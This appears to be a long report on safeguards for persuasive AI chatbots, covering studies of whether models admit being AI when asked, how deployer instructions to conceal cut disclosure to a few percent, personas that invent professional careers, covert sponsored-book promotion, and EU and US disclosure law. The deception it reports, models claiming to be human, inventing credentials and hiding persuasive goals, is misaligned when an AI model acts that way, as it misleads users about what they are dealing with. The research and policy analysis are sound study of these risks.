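Some people object that any duty to disclose would spoil role-play, because users of companion apps already know they are talking to a machine and have chosen the illusion. But that awareness may fade over a long relationship, which is an argument for reminding users even when they don't ask.

Gausen and colleagues say the user should decide when to break the illusion. The model stays in character until someone directly asks what it is, then answers plainly and offers to continue the story. They considered a fixed safe phrase that would always trigger disclosure, but rejected it because many users wouldn't know the phrase, an English one would be less useful to people who speak other languages, and anyone trying to defeat it would know which words to target.

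This seems a reasonable compromise for people who chose the fiction, since those who don't want a reminder needn't ask. It does less for people whose awareness that they are talking to an AI has faded so far that they no longer think to ask. Also, in a story about androids, "Are you human?" may be a line of dialogue, and a model following the rule would ruin the scene.

A broader exemption for role-play would be hard to limit, because the model often can't identify who wanted the role. A companion app and a romance scam can both begin with a deployer's instruction to be a charming 28-year-old, but only the companion app's user has agreed to the fiction.

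### Plain settings and assigned characters

For the March paper, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B and Hume's EVI, a voice system that also accepts text. They asked each model 20 versions of the identity question under each of 35 sets of instructions and repeated every combination ten times, for 7,000 text replies per model.

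When the instructions described a helpful assistant, most models said they were AI almost every time they were asked, although EVI did so much less often. When the instructions gave the model a name, sex and age, the disclosure rate fell below 50% for most of the text models. A longer description of the character's personality generally lowered the rate further, even when it didn't mention how to answer identity questions. An instruction to stay in character generally did too.

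Every model disclosed that it was an AI in fewer than 1.5% of text replies when instructed to conceal it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) similarly found that three earlier commercial models never disclosed this when instructed to keep up a human persona.

A fundraising agent usually has a role and often a name, so the role-play results are a better guide to its behaviour than the near-perfect results for plain assistants. But all 20 questions were machine-generated and in English, and each came at the very start of a conversation.

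### What people ask when they are unsure

Three months later, *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) replaced the machine-generated questions with ones from the public. In an initial survey of 503 people in the UK, 63% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then showed 784 people from 49 countries short scenes, such as a chat with a bank or a dating match, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They collected 3,152 written and spoken responses in five languages.

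| What people did | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" | 30.9% |
| Asked about the other party's life or background | "Are you married?" | 18.0% |
| Asked for something a machine might be unable to do | "Can we video call?" | 10.7% |
| Tried a trick that works on language models | Telling it to drop its instructions and supply a recipe | 3.2% |
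| Didn't probe identity | Carrying on, leaving, or asking about the company | 37.3% |

The first figure is a share of responses, although the paper describes it as the share of people who ask directly. Most people gave four responses. The last group also includes some people who misunderstood the task. Without that group, about half of the responses were direct questions (30.9 / 62.8 = 49%). The share is probably lower in everyday life, because these participants were told to find out what they were talking to.

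People were least likely to ask directly in the dating, scam and social-media scenes. On a dating site, the question could offend a real person. Disclosure on request therefore protects people less in some of the situations where deception would harm them most.

### How often the models disclosed

The main test used only the direct questions. The researchers gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about identity, and then asked it one of the questions. They tested 17 models in text and six in speech.

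| Developer | Disclosure in text | Disclosure in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 92%; Claude Opus 4.6: 66%; Claude Sonnet 4: 52% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 86%; o4-mini: 28%; GPT-4o: 13% | GPT-Audio: 57%; GPT-Audio-Mini: 48% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking: 55% | – |
| Mistral | Voxtral Small: 54%; Mistral Large: 8% | Voxtral Small: 48% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 41% | – |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B: 31%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 30%; Gemini 3 Flash: 23%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 13% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 30%; Gemini 3 Flash: 13%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 10% |
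| DeepSeek | R1: 23%; V3: 15% | – |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 12% | – |

Only six of the 17 text models said they were AI more than half the time. Across the full evaluation, 45% of replies disclosed that the model was AI, 20% were evasive and 35% claimed to be human. Another language model graded the replies and agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 305.

Some of these models have been used in persuasion experiments. Claude Opus 4.6, which raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, disclosed that it was an AI in about two-thirds of cases. GPT-4o, which talked people out of conspiracy theories, disclosed this in about one in eight.

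Newer models have since replaced many of those in the table. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, and Anthropic's newer models include Claude Fable 5.1. Neither appears to have comparable published results. The older results are a poor guide to how often these models disclose that they are AI, because disclosure rose sharply between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 but was lower in Claude Opus 4.6 than in the smaller and slightly older Claude Haiku 4.5.

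Disclosure also varied by setting. In text, models disclosed in 61% of companion and role-play scenes but only 23% of financial scams and 17% of dating scenes. They were therefore more likely to disclose to users who had chosen the pretense than to users who were being scammed. None of the scenes was a charity appeal. The closest was probably unsolicited outreach, where the rates were 22% and 29% in the two media, somewhat lower than the 35% and 40% for customer service.

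### Does the wording matter more than the model?

The institute concludes that the wording of the question affects disclosure more than the choice of model does. In its regression, wording accounted for 25.7% of the variation in disclosure in text, and the choice of model for 18.0%. In speech, the figures were 36.5% and 9.8%. The language of the conversation accounted for hardly any of the variation.

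These percentages are easier to interpret as changes in the chance of disclosure. The regression works in log-odds and assigns a fixed variance of π²/3, or 3.29, to chance. In text, that was 33.8% of the total, so the total variance was 3.29 / 0.338 = 9.73. Taking square roots gives the size of a typical difference, one standard deviation:

- **Wording:** √(0.257 × 9.73) = 1.58, enough to raise a 50% chance of disclosure to 83%
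- **Model:** √(0.180 × 9.73) = 1.32, enough to raise a 50% chance to 79%

In text, wording and model matter about equally. The gap is wider in speech, where the same calculation gives 87% for wording and 73% for the model. However, spoken questions also differ in accent, hesitation and sound quality, and the six speech models were more alike than the 17 text models. The model's share depends on which models the researchers included.

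Someone unsure whether they are talking to an AI may do better to rephrase the question than to repeat it. When the researchers ran the same question five times in separate conversations, the typical model gave the same kind of answer in more than 90% of runs. They didn't test whether a model that has just denied being an AI will disclose it when asked again in different words. Some wordings work poorly with every model, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only 40% of the time in reply to the least effective ones.

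### Instructions to conceal

The team then took the three best models in each medium and varied the deployer's instructions. With no role, these models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of cases. Giving them a role lowered that to between 52% and 78%, and an instruction to stay in character lowered it further. Adding a sentence that told the model not to disclose lowered it to between 3% and 27%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 90% with no role to less than 5%.

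The researchers tested only the best performers this way, but given the March results, the others are unlikely to resist better. A deployer who wants to pass a bot off as a person can currently avoid disclosure on request almost as easily as a label.

Longer conversations had no consistent effect on disclosure. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose much more or much less often, depending on the subject, although OpenAI's two audio models showed a worrying decline. A persuader asked after it has had time to build rapport may therefore answer differently from one asked at the start.

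### Claims to professional experience

Someone who doesn't ask "Are you an AI?" may still ask why they should trust the advice. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, four such questions, starting with how the model had acquired its knowledge. Any acknowledgement of being an AI counted as disclosure, even if the model otherwise stayed in character.

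| Instructions | Replies that disclosed |
|---|---|
| None, or a plain AI assistant | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

On the first question, the neurosurgeon persona disclosed that it was an AI only 3.8% of the time. One reply described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. The differences between professions are hard to interpret, because each had only one set of instructions and the neurosurgeon's gave it 25 years of experience at top medical centres. Larger models did not reliably disclose more often than smaller ones.

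These rates aren't comparable with those in *RealityTest*, because nobody directly asked the models what they were. The institute's rule wouldn't require a model to disclose that it is an AI when asked about its training or experience, so the model posing as a surgeon wouldn't have broken it. That is hard to accept when the agent is giving advice. In the study by Goel and colleagues, ChatGPT was more persuasive when labelled as an expert than as a layperson, and an invented career could plausibly have a similar effect.

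Diep also tried to increase disclosure without removing the neurosurgeon role. In this second run, models disclosed that they were AI in 22.7% of replies under the original instructions. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised this only to 26.2%, and describing the role as role-play lowered it to 12.4%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The effect of this last instruction ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of almost 90 in another, so deployers would have to test it on the model they use.

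### Making honest answers harder to switch off

An instruction to disclose helps a deployer who wants the model to be honest, but it does little against instructions to conceal. When Gausen and colleagues combined an instruction to disclose with one to hide the model's identity, GPT-4o and EVI disclosed less than 25% of the time, and in many cases never.

They therefore want developers to build disclosure into the model, and describe four ways to do it:

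- Reward honest answers about identity during training. The risk is that the model learns to scatter "As an AI" through conversations where nobody asked.
- Write the duty to disclose into the principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers in training. This makes the policy easy to read and edit, but principles can conflict or miss unusual cases.
- Train the model on instructions that have previously made it lie, so that it learns that a deployer may change its style but not its honesty about being an AI.
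- Add a filter that spots identity questions and blocks evasive replies. The classifiers that Gros and colleagues built in 2021 could do the spotting, though most of the indirect questions in the later survey would probably get past them.

The March paper doesn't test any of the four, but developers already use all of them against other kinds of harmful output, which is some reason to think they could work here. The jump from 13% for GPT-4o to 86% for GPT-5.1 also shows that one company's models can change a lot, although OpenAI may not have been aiming specifically at disclosure.

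Gausen and colleagues argue that disclosure is the only safeguard that deployers can't remove on their own. Their results show that this isn't yet true, and it may never be true for models with public weights, because a deployer who runs its own copy can remove a filter or retrain the model to lie. Better training would offer more protection when the developer hosts the model and the deployer can change only its instructions.

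## Which safeguards survive when the persuader can serve any purpose?

Disclosure that a chatbot is a machine has survived best, because European law now requires it whatever the chatbot is for. The safeguard that has fared worst is a beneficial aim, which Wang and colleagues put first. None of the laws described below requires a persuader to have one, and a deployer can replace a good aim with a bad one by editing a sentence.

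In the charity studies, one research team was responsible for every safeguard, whether or not it applied them all. With a general-purpose agent, that responsibility is split between parties who may never have met. One is the provider, which in EU law means whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers or runs it under their own name. A charity is both provider and deployer if it builds a chatbot on another company's model, but only the deployer if it rents a finished one.

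| Safeguard | Who was responsible in the charity studies | Who is responsible for a deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial aim | The researchers, who chose the charity | Whoever writes the instructions |
| Openness about identity | The researchers, who labelled Jessie for half of its users | The chatbot's provider, and the model's developer when people ask |
| Openness about purpose | The researchers, who mentioned the charity but not the plan to persuade | The deployer |
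| Consent to profiling | The researchers, who collected the data in a survey | The deployer, and any company that stores past chats |
| A responsible human | The research team | The deployer |
| Monitoring | The researchers, who had also fixed what Jessie could say | The deployer, and the developer if it hosts the model |

### A beneficial aim

Lawmakers have restricted harmful persuasion instead of requiring good purposes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Jessie's invented brother might count as a deceptive technique, but losing part of $2 isn't significant harm. So the ban probably doesn't cover most charity appeals, sales pitches or political arguments.

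A label doesn't exempt a system from that ban. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) stress that a system can meet every labelling duty and still be illegal.

Washington State has gone further for children. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, its new law restricts companion chatbots from asking minors for a gift or purchase by claiming that the relationship depends on it. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, is one of the few that target a specific persuasion tactic.

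Developers could refuse to serve bad aims, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models and customers. But experiments give little evidence that models check a deployer's aim when the request looks ordinary. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, models from five companies promoted books that the researchers picked at random, regardless of what suited the reader. In the British policy experiment, GPT-5.6 argued for whichever of 60 policies came up, under instructions to hide that aim.

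### Openness about identity in American law

California's bot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), is narrow. A deployer breaks it only by using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the conversation. The deception must also be meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. A deployer who discloses the bot isn't liable.

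Asking for a donation seems to fall outside both purposes. Someone who gives $1 to Save the Children hasn't bought anything, and the law doesn't mention charities. A court might decide differently if the donor got a raffle ticket in return. Sampson and Van Eecke note in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that the commercial purpose has generally been read broadly enough to include customer-service bots, but treating a gift as a purchase would be a much bigger step.

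Enforcement is also uncertain. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), an article in ABTL's newsletter for lawyers, Richard Schwartz pointed out that the legislature had set no specific penalty and hadn't said whether people misled by a bot could sue. The rule about bots applies to any public-facing website or app, though apparently not to ordinary phone calls like the lender's. Schwartz wrote that the law covers only social media platforms with at least 10 million users, but that figure comes from the definition of "online platform", a term the final text uses only to exempt platforms' service providers from any duty.

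The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) would have added a duty for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously. In August 2025, a committee held the bill back (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

Other states do not require proof of bad intent, but their rules cover different purposes. The New Jersey Legislature requires disclosure at the outset when a bot sells or advertises merchandise or real estate, or seeks support for a candidate, a party or a ballot question. Under the *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025), a business must give clear notice if its chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Neither rule mentions charities.

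Utah's AI disclosure law covers charitable solicitations, though only through a definition in another law. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter requires a supplier to disclose that a person is interacting with generative AI if the person clearly asks during a "consumer transaction". The Utah Code's *Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act* (2025) defines that term to include a charitable solicitation. A charity that regularly asks for money is therefore probably a supplier, and faces fines of up to $2,500 per violation. It can avoid them by disclosing the AI at the start of the interaction and throughout.

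The Utah rule covers only systems that generate "non-scripted" output, so it might not have applied to Jessie, which used stock sentences. It would apply to a language model doing the same job.

Utah's disclosure rule requires a clear question, which is a serious weakness. When the UK AI Security Institute asked people how they would find out what they were talking to, fewer than a third of the responses were direct questions. Someone who tries to find out by asking "Are you married?" gets no protection from the rule.

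The general federal ban on deceiving consumers backs up all these laws. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains that the ban requires a company to disclose a chatbot if people wouldn't expect one and if knowing would be likely to affect what they choose. The drop of almost 80% in sales in the disclosure experiments is very strong evidence that buyers care whether they are talking to a chatbot. It would be much harder to make that case about a text chatbot that nearly everyone recognises and that persuades equally well with a label.

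Many of the newest state laws concern companion chatbots. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, an overview by the law firm Wiley, describes rules in Washington, Connecticut and New York that require companion chatbots to repeat every three hours that they are AI. Many of these laws exempt bots that only handle customer service or other business operations. They usually wouldn't cover a fundraising or campaign bot either, unless it built a continuing relationship with the user.

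### Openness about identity in European law

The EU disclosure rule doesn't depend on the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 50*, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction. This isn't required where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person.

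The European Commission interprets that exception narrowly. It requires almost no doubt about what the system is, and people's general awareness of chatbots isn't enough. If children, elderly people or others who might be confused can access the system, the provider can't rely on the exception. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, while a helpdesk chatbot open to the public does not.

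The British policy experiment is only weak evidence that this is too strict. In it, 98% of the people who saw no label knew they had been talking to an AI, but they were adults who take online studies for pay. We can learn little from them about children or people who rarely use a computer, for whom the Commission wants the notice.

Several of the Commission's details matter for persuasion:

- The word "assistant" isn't enough, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions.
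- One prominent notice will usually do, but financial and health advice will probably need reminders.
- A system must disclose that it is AI when someone asks about its nature, and also when the conversation suggests that the person is confused.
- A notice isn't necessary if a human properly reviews the AI's text and sends it as the main partner in the conversation.

The third point is stricter than the UK institute's proposal, which covers only direct questions. A fundraising agent that mentioned having children would probably have to correct a donor who replied as a fellow parent. The last point leaves a gap, because a canvasser could send AI-written arguments without mentioning the AI.

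These details don't bind courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission approved the guidelines' content in July 2026 but deferred formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

Article 50 also puts this duty on the provider, not the deployer. It contains no matching duty for a charity that rents a labelled chatbot and hides the label, although consumer law may still apply. Gausen and colleagues want the model itself to disclose that it is an AI, partly because there may be no central platform to audit when many deployers run the same model in different countries. The Commission encourages developers of general-purpose models to build in such measures, but Article 50 explicitly covers only the systems that people build with those models.

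Developers' own rules don't yet fill this gap. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model never to deny being an AI when someone sincerely asks. Yet in the UK tests, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI less than 5% of the time when instructed to conceal it. Some of the other replies may have been evasions rather than outright denials, but they would leave a donor just as uninformed.

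Researchers can still run experiments like the one with Jessie. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, and one of the Commission's examples is a study of whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. Research ethics and data protection law continue to apply. A European lender that repeated the loan experiment couldn't use the exemption, because its chatbot would also be selling real loans.

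### Openness about purpose

Knowing that a persuader is an AI doesn't tell people its goal, and Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to reveal it. The European Commission comes closest to requiring this when it says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, must disclose whom they act for as well as what they are. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* argues that the Commission goes beyond the Act's wording by including any agent *capable* of interacting with people, when the Act refers to systems *intended* to do so.

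Even when an agent names its client, the user may not know what the client has told it to do. A bank's customer, for example, may not know that the bank has told its agent to recommend the worse of two funds.

Political advertising has a stronger rule. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it, EU Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be identified as such and to name their sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to target the advertisement, recipients must also be told the main criteria and logic used to select them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots but suggest it as a model for rules that would.

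The best test of sponsor disclosure comes from online shopping. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 American eBook readers each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

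The shop had five versions. The first was a search page that showed sponsored books first. The second used a chatbot that also showed them first but described every book neutrally. In the third, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The fourth added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to that chatbot. In the fifth, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without their noticing.

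Participants then said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books the system had favoured. They also chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. Finally, the researchers told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the cash.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books | Change in share keeping their book after the debriefing |
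|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Random choice would have produced 20%, so position alone and replacing the search page with a chat each made little difference. The instruction to persuade made a very large difference. The five models did not differ significantly from one another in any version.

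The labels and the warning reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which wasn't significant. That doesn't mean they had no effect. Using the standard errors of the two groups, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

−5.7 ± 1.96 × √(2.4² + 2.5²) = −12.5 to +1.1 points

The persuasive chatbot raised the choice of sponsored books 41.2 points above chance, so the labels could have removed anywhere from none to 30% of its effect. The researchers also recruited the unlabelled group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February, which weakens the comparison because randomisation did not balance the two groups.

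The transcripts suggest why labels might have so little effect. The doubts the chatbot raised about other books and its flat descriptions of them predicted people's choices better than its praise for sponsored books did. A "Sponsored" label doesn't help shoppers notice that the chatbot has undersold a different book. The model also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. However, the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so readers who were easier to persuade may also have prompted the chatbot to use them more.

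The debriefing seems to have had more effect than the labels. Between 30% and 39% of each group had kept their book at first, so a net fall of 5 points means roughly one keeper in seven changed their mind. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they evidently learned something new from the debriefing, although some may have been reacting only to the news that they had taken part in a study of manipulation.

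Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that the chatbot produced real conviction, because people kept the books it had promoted about as often as other groups kept theirs. I'm less sure. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, so their choices may not have meant much to them.

The chatbot was 20.5 points less persuasive when it hid its intent, because it toned down its tactics. A deployer who wants to avoid notice therefore gives up some persuasiveness, but even while hiding its intent, the chatbot got people to choose sponsored books at almost twice the rate of the search page.

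In the British experiment, by contrast, disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect. Participants saw the actual instructions, including the order to conceal, while the shoppers learned only which books the chatbot would promote. The experiments differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but people may not become much more resistant unless the deployer reveals what the agent has been told to do, not just who benefits.

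### Consent to profiling

EU data protection law requires a legal ground for using personal data, but consent is only one such ground. Article 50 of the AI Act also requires deployers to tell people when a system recognises their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits. The sensing headset that Wei and colleagues tested would probably count as such a system if a company sold it. The deployer would then have to inform the wearer, but Article 50 wouldn't require the wearer's agreement.

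Article 50 does not require disclosure of a profile that a model infers from ordinary text. The political advertising regulation requires an explanation of targeting, but on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's reading, this requirement does not cover chatbots. In the United States, Utah requires prominent disclosure of the AI in some conversations that collect health, financial or biometric data, but only when a member of a licensed profession is providing the service. This rule does not require disclosure of the profile.

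In the shopping experiment, this kind of tailoring happened within a single session. The openly persuasive chatbot used personalised arguments for sponsored books 65 percentage points more often than for other books. People may well want a bookseller to tailor its arguments to their tastes, but they hadn't agreed to have those tastes used to promote books chosen at random.

There is no good evidence on whether asking for consent would protect people. None of the persuasion experiments described so far randomly varied whether participants could refuse profiling. Evidence suggests that profiles add only a little to persuasion, so the question is less urgent for now, but the privacy problem remains.

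### A responsible human and continuous monitoring

Wang and colleagues wanted people to be able to contact the team behind a persuasive agent. The European Commission's demand that agents name whoever they act for would at least tell people where to complain, though it doesn't guarantee a reply. Utah deals with responsibility more directly. A company there can't defend itself against a consumer-protection claim by arguing that generative AI made the false statement.

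This is useful after the harm has happened, but a person deciding whether to donate needs an answer during the conversation. None of the experiments tested whether being able to reach a human changes what people decide.

Monitoring has become harder because a language model's replies don't come from a list that someone can read in advance. The deployer can usually read the transcripts. The developer may be able to if it hosts the model, but not if the deployer runs its own copy. For the most capable general-purpose models, the European Commission says measures to identify AI interactions may form part of the developer's duty to reduce systemic risks, but this doesn't amount to a duty to check every sales conversation.

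A monitor also has to know the agent's goal. In the shopping experiment, a reviewer who read one dull description of a book would have found nothing wrong with it. The researchers found the bias by comparing the model's descriptions of sponsored and other books, which they could do because they knew which books were sponsored. Human review in the Zurich experiment failed for a different reason, since the reviewers approved comments written in the voices of invented people.

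### One model with three goals

Suppose an agency builds a web chatbot called Emma on another company's language model and runs it under its own name for three clients. Emma's instructions are the same for each client except for the goal, which is to raise money for a children's hospital, sell headphones, or win votes for a candidate. The chat window has no label identifying Emma as an AI. Whether the agency must disclose this depends on both the client and the visitor's location.

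| Visitor's location | Donation | Headphones | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Apparently no duty | Only if the agency intends to deceive | Only if the agency intends to deceive |
| New Jersey | Not mentioned | At the start | At the start |
| Utah | If the visitor clearly asks | If the visitor clearly asks | Apparently no duty |
| Maine | Unclear | If a reasonable consumer could be misled | Apparently no duty |
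| European Union | At the start, unless obvious | At the start, unless obvious | At the start, unless obvious |

The table covers only the bot laws and Article 50, and general laws against fraud and deception also apply. Even so, the differences are hard to justify. In New Jersey, the hospital's donor gets less protection than the person buying headphones, although both are about to hand over money. In Utah, the voter gets less protection than either the donor or the buyer.

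California's double intent requirement may let an undisclosed bot legally canvass for the candidate with accurate but carefully selected facts. If the agency hides that Emma is a bot but every claim about the candidate is true, the agency may not have tried to deceive anyone about the content of the conversation.

In the European Union, the agency counts as Emma's provider, so it must make sure that visitors to all three versions know they are dealing with an AI and that Emma answers honestly when asked what it is. If the agency had rented a finished chatbot, those duties would fall on the company that supplied it. If Emma counts as an agent, it should also name the client. But no one would have to tell visitors that Emma was instructed, for example, to bring up guilt when a donor hesitates or to avoid mentioning the headphones' short battery life. Omitting an important defect might break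 consumer law, but nothing obviously forbids the appeal to guilt.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The case that safeguards survive relies more on older laws than on bot laws. Schwartz argued that almost any conduct that broke California's bot law in a commercial setting would also support a claim of fraud or negligent misrepresentation, if the victim reasonably relied on the false statement. If a bot like Emma invents a sick child to raise money, the lie is as wrong as it would be coming from a human. In the EU, the ban on misleading commercial practices applies in addition to Article 50.

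Supporters of this view can also point to a drawback of stronger disclosure. Revealing the British chatbot's aim made it less persuasive, even though it argued from facts and evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the aim also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted harsher penalties for the campaign. A health service that used a chatbot to correct false beliefs about vaccines could face the same reaction, so a rule that weakens every persuader equally might not leave people better informed.

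Legislators have mostly chosen to require identity labels, which do very little to reduce persuasion when people already know they are talking to an AI, as will increasingly be the case with text chatbots. Labels can matter a great deal when people don't know, as in the loan calls, but whether the rules in several American states require one depends on intent, the purpose of the conversation, or whether someone asks the right question.

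I think the existing rules are adequate, at least on paper, against an agent that lies, but much weaker against one that tells the truth selectively for a client whose goal the user can't see. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro propose separating recommendations from commercial goals, having independent auditors inspect the instructions, or limiting the techniques that shopping agents can use. Their experiment didn't test any of these.

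Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that deployers required to state an agent's purpose may lie, so they want the statement to be binding and open to audit. Auditing should be easier with a language model than with a human salesperson, whose real orders may never have been written down. An auditor can compare the public statement with the instructions the model receives. That check would fail if the deployer had trained the goal into the model instead of including it in those instructions.
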